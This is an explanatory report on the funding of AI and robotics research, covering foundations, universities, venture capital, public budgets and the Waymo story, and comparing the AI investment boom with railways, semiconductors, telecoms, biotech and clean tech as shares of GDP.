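Cloud credits are the cheapest form of support for a company to give, because a $5,000 credit costs the provider less than $5,000 to honour. Credits usually expire, often after a year, and laboratories can use them only on the donor's machines, not to pay students. A laboratory that builds its software around one provider may also have to pay full price once the credits run out. Companies can give larger sums to chosen partners. In March 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models to a group of 15 institutions, mostly universities.

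### Foundations

Foundations provide only 3% of the money for university computing research, at least in the official figures, but some have made large commitments to AI in recent years.

| Funder | Commitment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | Up to $500m over 15 years, from 2021 | An institute at Harvard for natural and artificial intelligence |
| Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $125m over five years, from 2022 | AI2050, fellowships for work on hard problems in AI |
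| Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy | About $40m in 2025 | Technical research on AI safety |
| Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations including MacArthur | $500m over five years, from 2025 | AI's effects on work, education, democracy and culture |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn, announced in 2025 without a timetable | Health research and protection against AI risks |

The first four total about $200 million a year, less than half the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Half of the $200 million is for Humanity AI, which supports little technical research.

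The OpenAI Foundation could change the scale of AI philanthropy. It held about 26% of OpenAI after the company's reorganisation in October 2025, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. But most of its wealth is in shares of the company it oversees, so how much it can give depends on OpenAI's commercial success. That tie also makes it an awkward funder for anyone who wants to criticise OpenAI.

Foundations usually give their staff much more power over grants than the NSF does. Applicants to Coefficient Giving's 2025 call began with a 300-word outline, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks. AI2050 chooses people and supports them for several years. This approach is faster and can favour unusual ideas, but it depends as heavily on a few people's judgement as ARPA's early grants did.

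The best argument for foundations is that they fund research with no customer and no obvious government programme. CIFAR's support for neural networks, partly from private donors, is the classic example. A current one is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It publishes its models with their training data and code, so outsiders can study how a model came to behave as it does. Its OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, according to Stanford HAI, mainly because the institute selected its training data carefully. The institute no longer relies on philanthropy alone, as the NSF and Nvidia promised it $75 million and $77 million respectively for open models in 2025.

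Private funding can also end suddenly. The owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed the FTX Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes by September 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November. Some grant holders never received their promised grants, and others had to consider returning money they had already spent.

### People, methods and independent checks

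Defenders of university research first cite the ideas it produces. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Taufer and colleagues point out that NSF grants supported Barto's research for years before it became part of every major AI system.

That work is decades old, but there are recent examples. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published FlashAttention, which speeds up transformers by moving less data in and out of a chip's slower memory. A year later a Stanford group introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on people's preferences between answers. Developers had been training a separate model to predict those preferences and then using it to train the main one. Meta used the Stanford method for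 Llama 3.1. Neither method needed a frontier-scale budget, because the researchers could show that it worked on smaller models and companies could then test it on large ones.

Taufer and colleagues list questions that the market may neglect, such as why large models generalise to new cases and how to learn from limited data. Some of these questions are less neglected than the list suggests. Frontier labs would gain a great deal from models that needed less data, and several have large teams trying to explain models' decisions. However, labs have less reason than universities to publish what they find, and this may be a more important difference than which questions they study.

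In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and instead judge the quality of research, keep track of where knowledge comes from, and act as a counterweight to private interests. These roles would cost far less than training models, and universities have no products of their own to protect.

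It would still depend on companies' cooperation. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Stanford HAI, and offered 45 only through an interface they control. A researcher can send such a model questions but can't examine its workings or repeat its training. The developer can also close the researcher's account. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed a letter asking AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith. Downloadable models avoid the problem, but they are rarely the most capable.

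Successful university projects that evaluate AI can also become companies. Berkeley students started Chatbot Arena in 2023 as a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Labs soon advertised their rankings. In 2025 the project became a company, raised $100 million from investors and began selling evaluations to the developers it ranks. It would have struggled to raise that much in grants, but it now has a financial reason to keep those developers happy.

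The supply of people is the strongest part of the universities' case, but it has started to weaken. The 63 departments that CRA has followed since 2020 awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, about 50% more than five years earlier. Most of these graduates began their studies before 2021. In 2025, new enrolment in computer science fell by 15% at doctoral level and 12.9% at undergraduate level, according to CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. The survey lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes of the wider decline in student numbers.

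Departments enrolled fewer doctoral students even though foreign applications rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025, and American applications by 44%. This was probably because some departments could not be sure of paying students for five or six years, and some accepted students could not get visas. At least 64% of the new computer science students in 2025 came from abroad. A doctorate takes so long that companies and universities won't feel most of the shortfall until about 2030.

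## Robotics and how its funding differs from software AI

Investors put between $20 billion and $41 billion into robotics companies in 2025, according to the main trackers. The higher figure is about what OpenAI raised in a single round that March. Robot makers also have to pay for moulds, spare parts and assembly lines, which most software companies don't need.

### From prototype to production

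The table compares a typical new robot with a software product built on an existing AI model.

| Stage | Robot | Software product |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Engineers build a few machines by hand over several months | Programmers build a first version in days or weeks on rented computers |
| Testing | Machines run until parts fail, and each redesign means waiting for new parts | Automatic tests take minutes, and a few users try the product |
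| Preparing to sell | The company orders moulds, signs up suppliers and sets up an assembly line | The company rents more computing |
| First customers | A trial at one site, with engineers connecting the robot to other machinery | Customers sign up online |
| After the sale | Repairs, spare parts and visits from technicians | One update reaches every customer |

Changing a robot's design late is especially expensive. If a wrist joint wears out after 2,000 hours, the maker has to redesign it, wait for parts and test the new joint for another 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks of continuous running. It may also have to replace the joints in robots it has already sold. One of venture capital's main advantages is that investors can stop after a cheap early trial. This option is less useful in robotics because many of a robot's faults appear only after the expensive stages have begun.

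Training data also costs more in robotics. Language models learned from text already on the internet, but no comparable store of robot movements existed. To train its 2022 model RT-1, Google spent 17 months recording about 130,000 attempts at everyday tasks with 13 robots, or roughly 20 a day per robot. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists the supply of high-quality training data among the factors that will determine how fast AI improves robots.

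Robotics companies usually have lower profit margins than software companies. The robotics division of the Swiss engineering company ABB, one of the world's largest makers of factory robots, earned about 12 cents of operating profit on each dollar of sales in 2024, compared with 47 cents for Microsoft in its latest financial year. Margins also vary a lot between kinds of robot. F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), a review by an American venture capital firm, gives profits before interest, tax and depreciation of 8% and 10% of revenue for two large Chinese makers of cleaning robots. The figure for the biggest surgical robot company is 35%, partly because hospitals regularly buy replacement instruments.

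Many companies now rent out robots instead of selling them. This makes it easier for customers to try one, but the maker has to pay for the hardware up front. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to build, rents for $8,500 a month and costs $2,000 a month to run. The maker gets its money back after about 15 months, and needs $100 million before it can rent out a thousand robots. A software company can add a thousand customers without building anything for each of them, although AI products use a lot of computing.

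The $8,500 monthly rent comes from Agility Robotics, an American company whose humanoid robot, Digit, moves containers in warehouses and factories. *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) reports that Agility compares this price with a labour cost of about $30 an hour. A robot working one eight-hour shift on 21 days a month would cost the customer about $51 an hour. To match the human cost, it would have to work 283 hours a month, or nearly 14 hours on each of those days, and longer if it worked more slowly than a person. Agility puts its own cost of running Digit at $10 to $12 an hour, but it published these figures while preparing to sell shares to the public.

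In *Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics*, the software developer O’Shei (2026) disputes optimists' expectation that general-purpose AI models will do for robots what they did for office software. He argues that a person can reread a bad summary, but a robot arm that misjudges friction can stop a whole production line, and such stoppages can wipe out the expected savings on labour. He gives no data on how often they happen, and better models should make them rarer. Robot makers will still have maintenance costs that software companies don't, because training in simulation won't stop sensors from drifting or joints from wearing out.

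### Why the 2025 totals differ

PitchBook puts venture funding for robotics in 2025 at $27.6 billion. *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026) reports $4.0 billion in the first quarter, $11.9 billion in the second, $5.9 billion in the third and $5.8 billion in the fourth. The year's total came from 1,009 deals and made up 5.5% of the world's venture capital. F-Prime uses PitchBook's data but gets $20.4 billion. *Robotics Funding Rounds by Month* (Keay, 2026), a newsletter that lists deals as they happen, gives about $35 billion. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported $40.7 billion, the same as CB Insights' total for robotics hardware and software.

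*Robotics Startup Funding 2025-2026*, from the market-research seller New Market Pitch, used much stricter criteria and counted only $4.58 billion in startup funding in the year to June 2026. It left out consumer robots, hobby drones, rounds of undisclosed size and any company that gets less than about 80% of its business from robotics.

| Tracker | Total | Area | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
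| New Market Pitch | $4.6bn, July 2025 to June 2026 | World | Companies that make almost only professional robots |
| F-Prime | $20.4bn, 2025 | Americas, Europe and Israel | Robots, drones and self-driving vehicles |
| Javaheri, for PitchBook | $27.6bn, 2025 | World | Robots and drones, with no category for self-driving cars |
| Keay | About $35bn, 2025 | Not stated | A broad list that includes biotech robotics |
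| CB Insights | $40.7bn, 2025 | World | Robotics hardware and software |

Much of the gap between F-Prime's and PitchBook's figures comes from F-Prime leaving out China, Japan and South Korea. F-Prime also sorts companies by hand. According to its *State of Robotics 2025* (2025), staff took every company in PitchBook that seemed related to robotics and had raised at least $3 million over five years, then removed those that didn't belong.

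Drones have the largest effect on PitchBook's figure. They received $6.2 billion in 2025, mostly for military use, and surgical robots received $1.1 billion. Excluding both lowers the total from $27.6 billion to $20.3 billion. Adding self-driving vehicles would have raised the total by only about $1 billion that year, based on F-Prime, which reports their funding as $0.9 billion in one place and $1.3 billion in another.

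In other years self-driving vehicles matter far more, and including them can hide a boom in the rest of robotics.

| Series | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, no category for self-driving cars | $13.7bn | $27.7bn | +102% |
| F-Prime, with self-driving vehicles | $19.9bn | $20.4bn | +3% |
| F-Prime, without self-driving vehicles | $11.5bn | $19.5bn | +70% |

PitchBook's $27.6 billion is the best worldwide figure because its categories are public and it covers Asia. Keay's total is $7 billion higher and CB Insights' is $13 billion higher, probably because they include more types of companies, such as self-driving firms and software makers. Checking this would require comparing the individual deals.

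### Humanoids

Funding totals are least settled for humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* puts investment at about $3 billion in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024, citing a funding report by an engineers' society. *From Punchline to Platform*, by the law firm Foley, gives $3.7 billion. F-Prime's figure is higher, at $6.1 billion, even though it excludes Asia, because it includes companies that develop AI models for controlling robots and may never build a humanoid. Thirteen rounds of $100 million or more supplied about 95% of that total.

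State of AI predicted that humanoid investment would fade because the companies lacked a product that customers clearly wanted, but it now acknowledges that investors were willing to pay before such a product existed. The American company Figure raised more than $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its value 19 months earlier. According to F-Prime, Figure's second robot, Figure 02, worked for 1,250 hours at a BMW factory and loaded more than 90,000 parts. This was a real industrial trial, but the hours equal only about seven months of full-time work for one person.

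Investors valued the robotics startup Figure at seven times the $5.4 billion that SoftBank agreed in 2025 to pay for ABB's robotics division, an established robot maker with sales of $2.3 billion a year. They were paying for a small chance that one robot design, running one AI model, could do thousands of different jobs.

### Investment in 2026

Robotics investment has risen steeply in 2026. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports that F-Prime counted $50.7 billion by the end of September and projected $60.7 billion for the year. F-Prime also revised its 2025 total up to $22.1 billion. These totals almost certainly exclude China, although Faisal calls them global, because the figures for 2022 to 2024 exactly match F-Prime's earlier series, which excluded it. The self-driving company Waymo raised $16 billion of the $50.7 billion in a single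 round. The remaining $34.7 billion is still more than the total for all of 2025.

Robotics start-ups worldwide raised $9.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to Crunchbase figures cited in Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*. That is about 6% of the $159 billion that all start-ups raised in the quarter. Robotics funding has grown quickly, but its share of venture capital has not grown much because investment in other AI companies has also increased.

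The start-up database Dealroom counted $8.7 billion in funding for humanoid robots in 2026 by 22 July, more than twice the usual estimates for all of 2025. China received about two-thirds of it, or nearly $6 billion. A broader Chinese category, "embodied AI", covers AI-powered robots of any shape that can sense and act in the physical world. Chinese companies in this category raised 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). This total is larger than Dealroom's because it includes many robots with wheels or four legs, as well as some companies that mainly develop models.

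European robotics start-ups raised much less, taking in €1.6 billion of equity in the first half of 2026, 95% of it in ten rounds, according to Tech.eu's *Robotics funding in H1 2026* (2026).

Customers are buying more humanoid robots, though often for display. HumanoidMegaHub reports that makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to estimates by the research firm Counterpoint, with theme parks, shops and public venues accounting for most of the recent growth. Liu Yinghang, a partner at the Chinese advisory firm Scale Partners, told Yicai that robots limited to demonstrations, marketing and research would have only short-term commercial value.

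### Public money for robotics

The US government's budget for robotics research has been shrinking. The table gives the National Science and Technology Council's figures for "intelligent robotics and autonomous systems", in millions of dollars.

| Agency | 2024, actual | 2025, estimate | 2026, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence department | 346.9 | 287.2 | 197.0 |
| NSF | 52.6 | 53.6 | 18.6 |
| NASA | 24.8 | 17.9 | 17.2 |
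| NIH | 23.1 | 23.1 | 13.7 |
| Energy department, including nuclear weapons agency | 28.9 | 17.4 | 14.1 |
| All others | 23.9 | 28.7 | 18.1 |
| Total | 500.2 | 427.9 | 278.7 |

The defence department provides about two-thirds of the money, so military needs strongly influence publicly funded robotics. The NSF faced the deepest cut among the large funders, at 65%. Congress rejected most of the cuts proposed for 2026, so actual spending is probably higher than the request. DARPA reports nothing under this heading, most likely because it classifies its robotics work as AI or under other subjects.

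Relative to private investment, federal research funding is larger in robotics than in AI as a whole. For every $100 that investors put into robotics companies in the Americas in 2025, the US government spent about $2.60 on robotics research. The equivalent for AI was about $1.50. Neither ratio includes research inside large companies.

The industry association International Federation of Robotics reviewed public research programmes in 13 countries in 2025. Most of the sums are modest.

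| Place | Programme | Budget | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Key Special Program on Intelligent Robots | $45m | Updated July 2024 |
| South Korea | Fourth Basic Plan on Intelligent Robots | $128m | 2024–2028 |
| European Union | Robotics-related research calls | €174m ($184m) | 2023–2025 |
| Japan | Moonshot programme | $440m or ¥25bn | 2020–2050 |

South Korea's plan averages about $26 million a year and the EU's about $61 million. Japan's two figures don't agree, since ¥25 billion is only about $170 million at recent exchange rates. Robots that learn and work alongside people are only part of the Moonshot programme, which has ten goals. The federation puts the US defence department's 2023 spending on autonomy and robotics at $10.3 billion. That is about 30 times the department's funding for robotics research in 2024, so most of it must have gone on buying and developing equipment.

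China's $45 million programme is a poor measure of its public support because the state funds robot makers mainly by buying shares in them, as its guidance funds do. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund has invested in Galbot and Deep Robotics, and investors backed by local governments, such as Shenzhen Capital Group, have together funded at least 12 firms, according to Yicai. Nobody has published how much of the $13.8 billion came from the state.

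### What large companies pay for

Car makers have reason to fund robots because they know how to manufacture complicated machines and could use humanoids in their own factories. Hyundai bought control of Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid Atlas, in 2021. Tesla is converting car assembly lines in California to make its Optimus robot and aims to produce a million a year, F-Prime reports. Tesla now plans to sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027, according to the newsletter Briefs. In China, the car makers SAIC and BAIC have invested in robotics start-ups.

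Amazon pays for robots because it moves so many parcels. It bought the warehouse-robot company Kiva for $775 million in 2012 and had deployed more than a million robots by 2025. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon has also built an AI model with 62 billion parameters to control robots. The model runs on 500 machines, or about one in every 2,000 robots in the fleet.

Google has funded robotics less consistently. It bought Boston Dynamics and several other robotics companies in 2013, sold Boston Dynamics to SoftBank in 2017, and closed another robotics unit in 2023. Google DeepMind now develops models that control robots, and will receive some of Boston Dynamics' first production Atlas robots.

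Nvidia wants robot makers to buy its chips. It has invested in Figure and is preparing a standard humanoid kit for university researchers that combines a body from the Chinese company Unitree with an Nvidia computer. The kit could save a laboratory months of engineering, and students who learn on it will probably keep using Nvidia's tools.

None of these companies publishes how much it spends on robotics research, so the investment totals leave out money from some of the largest funders, including most of what Google spent on self-driving cars.

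### From a desert race to Waymo

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. Congress wanted a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to be driverless by 2015, and progress under ordinary research contracts was slow. Fifteen vehicles qualified, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, covered just over seven miles before getting stuck.

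DARPA doubled the prize and repeated the race in October 2005. This time five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford's entry won in just under seven hours, using software that learned from examples to recognise drivable ground. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town on a closed air base, where vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other cars. Six vehicles finished. Carnegie Mellon won the $2 million first prize, ahead of Stanford and Virginia Tech.

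DARPA paid out $5.5 million in prizes over the three races, but developing the technology to that point cost more. The agency gave 11 teams up to $1 million each to prepare for the last race. Car makers, other sponsors and the universities also contributed money, and Carnegie Mellon had worked on self-driving vehicles with DARPA funding since the 1980s.

Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, was by then working at Google, where he started a self-driving car project in 2009. He brought in engineers from several of the teams, including Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon and Dmitri Dolgov of Stanford. Google's founders challenged them to build a car that could drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without human help, and they succeeded in about two years.

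Google spent $1.1 billion on its self-driving car project between 2009 and 2015, according to documents from a later court case. That was at least 65 times DARPA's prizes and preparation money combined. Google made the project a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020, Waymo opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix, Arizona. The project was by then more than 11 years old, and a normal venture fund would already have been trying to sell its stake.

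Waymo first took outside money in 2020 and has since raised about $27 billion, some of it from its parent company, Alphabet. Its two largest rounds were $5.6 billion in 2024, at a valuation of $45 billion, and $16 billion in early 2026, at $126 billion.

Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). They had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June, and Waymo's own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. But California barred the cars from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure. Revenue is small compared with the investment. At a hypothetical average fare of $20, half a million rides a week would bring in about $520 million a year. The 2026 round alone equals about 30 years of fares at that rate.

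The races helped public money attract private money by showing that the problem was solvable and bringing together people companies could hire. But judging prizes by Waymo alone would be misleading. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its driverless taxi company, Cruise, before giving up in December 2024, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Google could keep funding Waymo partly because its advertising profits covered the losses.

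### Is robotics becoming more like software AI?

Among the largest deals, robotics funding now looks much like software AI funding. Rounds of at least $100 million account for about four-fifths of robotics funding in F-Prime's latest figures, compared with 73% of AI venture capital in the OECD's 2025 data. In 2026, Skild AI raised $1.4 billion and Physical Intelligence raised $1 billion to develop models that control many kinds of robot. Both companies resemble frontier labs because they spend heavily on training and leave most manufacturing to others. AI labs are also moving into robotics. Meta has bought a humanoid start-up and OpenAI has begun hiring for robotics, while DeepSeek and Moonshot are working on robot models in China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*.

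Most robot makers have seen little of this money. F-Prime found that investment in early and middle-sized rounds had been flat for five years. *From Surge to Sobriety*, its report on 2024, puts early rounds at 15% to 20% of robotics investment, compared with 20% to 30% in venture capital generally. Warehouse robots have some of the best-proven uses, yet investment in them fell by 28.5% in 2025, according to Javaheri. Several farm robot makers closed that year.

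Military demand also sets robotics funding apart from software AI funding. Defence and security companies received $8 billion of PitchBook's 2025 robotics total, more than any other category, and their investors are betting that governments will buy their products. Keay reports that Brian Schimpf, who runs Anduril, the largest American defence start-up, has warned of a bubble in defence technology.

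Investors also have trouble getting their money out. PitchBook recorded robotics exits worth $157 million in 2025, less than 1% of what investors put in. That figure is probably too low, because F-Prime lists three acquisitions that year worth $600 million or more. PitchBook may have left them out because venture funds didn't own the companies or the price was unclear. Exits are easier in China, where Yicai counts ten robotics-related listings in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026 and 16 more companies waiting for approval.

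Governments can also block the sale of a robotics business. Wessling (2026) reports in *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics* that Chinese regulators stopped the purchase in November 2026 over fears that data from the robots would go abroad to train AI models.

Developers of robot AI models are now funded in much the same way as software AI companies, while companies that build and maintain machines mostly are not. If rented robots begin to earn steady fees, banks could lend against those fees, as they do for lorries or aircraft. Loans would suit the cost of building thousands of machines better than venture capital does, but lenders will first want several years of evidence on how long the robots last.

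## How the mix compares with earlier technology booms

Robots, like some expensive technologies before them, need money long before they have enough customers. Shareholders paid for Britain's railways in the 1840s, and lenders paid for much of America's fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. Many of them lost heavily, but the public used the networks for decades. By contrast, profitable companies have paid for most of AI's data centres so far. They also pay for most AI research, whereas governments paid for the research behind the early internet and biotechnology.

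### British railways in the 1840s

Private money paid for the early engineering of Britain's railways. Colliery owners near Newcastle employed George Stephenson, who built his first locomotive for them in 1814. The government paid for almost none of the later railway construction, but Parliament passed a separate act for each line, which let the railway company buy land from owners who didn't want to sell.

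Investors in British railways usually paid a deposit of 5% to 10% on a new share and owed the rest in instalments over several years, so many people promised more than they could easily pay. In 1846 Parliament approved more than 4,500 miles of line, over twice the length of the network in 1843. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about 7% of British GDP.

British railway shares started falling in 1845 and had lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Shareholders bore most of the losses because Parliament normally limited a railway's borrowing to a third of its share capital. About a third of the approved lines were never built. Even so, the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850, and trains still run on much of it.

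The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues that investors in the railway mania could have foreseen their losses. Existing railways published their traffic figures, and he showed in 2010 that demand would have had to grow implausibly fast for railways to pay the dividends investors expected. The financial historian Gareth Campbell is less critical of them. He found in a 2012 study that share prices roughly matched the dividends railways paid in the next few years, and that investors went wrong by not looking further ahead.

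### Semiconductors and the military customer

AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947. In 1958 and 1959, Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor developed the first integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one small chip. All three companies funded this work mainly with their own money.

The American military mattered most as a customer. It needed small, light electronics for missiles and would pay prices that no radio maker could afford. Other buyers soon followed, according to figures in the economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the semiconductor industry.

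| Year | Government share of American integrated circuit sales | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1964 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1966 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1968 | 37% | $2.33 |

Early chip orders, chiefly for the Minuteman II missile and NASA's Apollo spacecraft, gave manufacturers practice. They learned to make more working chips from each slice of silicon, so the price fell and computer makers began to buy them.

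American companies sold about $540 million of semiconductors in 1960, only 0.1% of GDP. They also needed little outside capital. Fairchild Camera and Instrument started its semiconductor subsidiary in 1957 with about $1.4 million. Some investors lost money when a craze for newly listed electronics shares ended in 1962. Makers of vacuum tubes gradually lost their market. The companies, suppliers and trained engineers that remained became the core of Silicon Valley.

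### The internet and telecoms to 2001

ARPA paid for the ARPANET, which began linking university computers in 1969, and for much of the work on the rules that let separate networks exchange data. Between 1986 and 1995 the National Science Foundation spent about $200 million on a national network for universities, then let companies take over carrying the traffic. Programmers at an NSF-supported computing centre in Illinois wrote Mosaic, an early web browser, and several of them later built Netscape's browser.

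Private spending was thousands of times larger. After Congress opened the telecoms market to more competition in 1996, companies invested over $500 billion in five years, most of it borrowed. Venture capital reached about $105 billion in 2000, or 1% of American GDP, almost exactly the share that start-ups of all kinds raised in 2025.

Network builders often repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean a twelvefold rise each year. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman calculated in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. That was still very fast, but far too slow to fill the new cables. The Nasdaq share index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and their shareholders and bondholders lost most of their money. Most of the new fibre lay unused, and later buyers got it for a small fraction of its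 cost. Cheap capacity then helped online video and cloud computing grow.

### Biotechnology

Public money paid for much of the science behind genetic engineering. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed how to put new genes into bacteria. Three years later Boyer and Robert Swanson founded Genentech with $100,000 from the venture firm Kleiner & Perkins. The drug company Eli Lilly helped pay to develop Genentech's human insulin and then sold it. At many later start-ups, investors likewise paid for early work and a drug company took on the expensive trials.

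Government funding stayed important after the drug industry matured. In 2018 Ekaterina Galkina Cleary and colleagues found that the NIH had funded research related to all 210 new medicines that American regulators approved between 2010 and 2016. More than 90% of that research was on the parts of the body that the medicines act on, and companies did most of the work on the medicines themselves.

American biotech companies spent $17.9 billion on R&D in 2003, about 0.16% of GDP, while the NIH's budget was $27 billion. Investors did poorly as a group. Gary Pisano of Harvard Business School calculated in 2006 that listed biotech firms had made almost no combined profit in 30 years, and would have lost heavily without Amgen. Through its booms and slumps, the industry has produced new medicines and a steady supply of experienced founders.

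### Clean technology from 2006 to 2011

Venture funds put more than $25 billion into American clean-energy start-ups in these six years and lost over half of it, according to a 2016 study by Benjamin Gaddy, Varun Sivaram and Francis O'Sullivan. That averaged about $4 billion a year, or only 0.03% of GDP. Companies developing new materials, chemicals and processes did worst, which fits Lerner and Nanda's argument about the limits of venture capital.

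The science behind the clean-technology boom came largely from public laboratories and universities, and the US government also lent money for construction. The Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, whose solar panels did not need costly silicon. Silicon prices then collapsed, Chinese factories expanded with cheap credit from state banks, and Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. Its private investors lost about $1 billion. The department also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it nine years early. By late 2014 the loan programme had earned slightly more in interest than the roughly $780 million it had lost on failures.

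### AI beside the earlier booms

The sizes in the table measure different things, because nobody has published the same statistic for all six.

| Boom | Who paid for the science | Who paid for the build-out | Size relative to GDP | Who lost money | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Mine owners and railway companies | Private shareholders | About 7% (construction, 1847) | Shareholders | A national network |
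| US semiconductors, 1950s–60s | Companies, with military help | Companies, from military sales | 0.1% (sales, 1960) | Buyers of electronics shares | Skills, suppliers and cheap chips |
| US internet and telecoms, to 2001 | Government | Lenders, share buyers and VC | Roughly 1% (telecoms investment, yearly average) | Shareholders and bondholders | Fibre and internet companies |
| US biotechnology, from 1976 | Mostly the NIH | VC, share buyers and drug companies | 0.16% (industry R&D, 2003) | Many investors | Medicines and research firms |
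| US clean technology, 2006–11 | Mostly government | VC and public loans | 0.03% (VC, yearly average) | Venture funds and some public lenders | Tesla and a few other survivors |
| US AI, to 2026 | Government for decades, now mostly companies | Large companies' profits, and increasingly debt | About 2.5% (computers, communications equipment and data centres, 2026) | Not yet known | So far, AI models, data centres and power connections |

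Only the railway and telecom booms resemble the AI boom in scale. Biotechnology is more comparable to AI research than to the AI construction boom. Companies spent an estimated $64–140 billion on AI research in the United States in 2025. That was 0.2% to 0.5% of GDP, more than biotech's share in 2003. Public funding for AI research was about 0.01% of GDP, compared with 0.24% for the NIH in 2003.

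### Measuring AI against GDP

Dividing spending by GDP makes it possible to compare booms across two centuries of changing prices and populations, but the spending and the GDP must cover the same area. The four biggest technology companies expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, about 2.2% of American GDP or 0.6% of the world's. These companies build around the world, so the American percentage includes spending in other countries.

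Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that spending inside the United States on data centres and the computers and communications equipment that fill them is about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Some of this spending would have happened without an AI boom, since companies always replace old computers. Furman also measures the amount above the 2015–2022 trend, which was 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI similarly counts only above-trend spending on computers when it estimates data-centre investment. The above-trend figure is the better measure of the change, though it misses any AI servers that companies bought in place of ordinary ones.

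The boom has added much less than 1.3% to GDP. An imported chip counts as investment, but statisticians then subtract it as an import, so it adds nothing to American output. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra equipment and construction comes from abroad:

1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3%

He gets the same answer, 0.3%, from the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which also accounts for higher interest rates and for spending by people who earn money from the boom. Adding the rise in share prices, which makes households feel richer and spend more, brings the effect to about 0.6%. The import share could be higher still. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and AI-related imports made roughly equal and opposite contributions to the GDP accounts in the third quarter.

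British railway builders bought mostly British iron and hired British labourers, whereas American AI investment relies more on imports. Investment booms that make up equal shares of GDP can therefore have very different effects on jobs and output. The reliance on imports also limits the damage if the AI boom ends, because imports would fall along with investment. In the model, losing both the construction boom and the gains in AI share prices would cut American growth by about half a percentage point in the first year. But the model treats a bust as a boom in reverse, so it probably understates the harm if lenders fail.

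The largest estimates of AI investment are forecasts. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects it to average 3.63% of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, a total of $10.3 trillion. He compares this with investment in American railways in the late 19th century, which averaged 2.2%, according to Schneider (2026), in *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. Interstate highways and the telecoms boom each took a little over 1%.

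The forecast depends heavily on which spending is counted. Van Nieuwerburgh prices a one-gigawatt campus at $41 billion and expects the country to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. Multiplying the two gives $7.5 trillion, so roughly $2.8 trillion of his total must be for campuses that open later. Leaving those out would lower the average to about 2.6% of GDP, only slightly above the railways. His estimates, including the historical ones, also changed noticeably in six months. His March 2026 draft forecast 2.8% for AI and put the railways at 2.4%, highways at 1.6% and telecoms at 0.8%.

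Comparing an average with a peak is also misleading. The research firm Exante estimates that American railway spending peaked at 6% of GDP in the 1880s, and puts spending on AI data centres at 1.2% in 2025, according to *Intelligent infrastructure*, a newsletter from the investment company Robeco.

| Estimate for AI | Share of American GDP | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Robeco, citing Exante | 1.2% | AI data centres, forecast for 2025 |
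| Furman, above trend | 1.3% | Extra spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment, third quarter of 2026 |
| Furman, total | About 2.5% | All spending on the same items, late 2026 |
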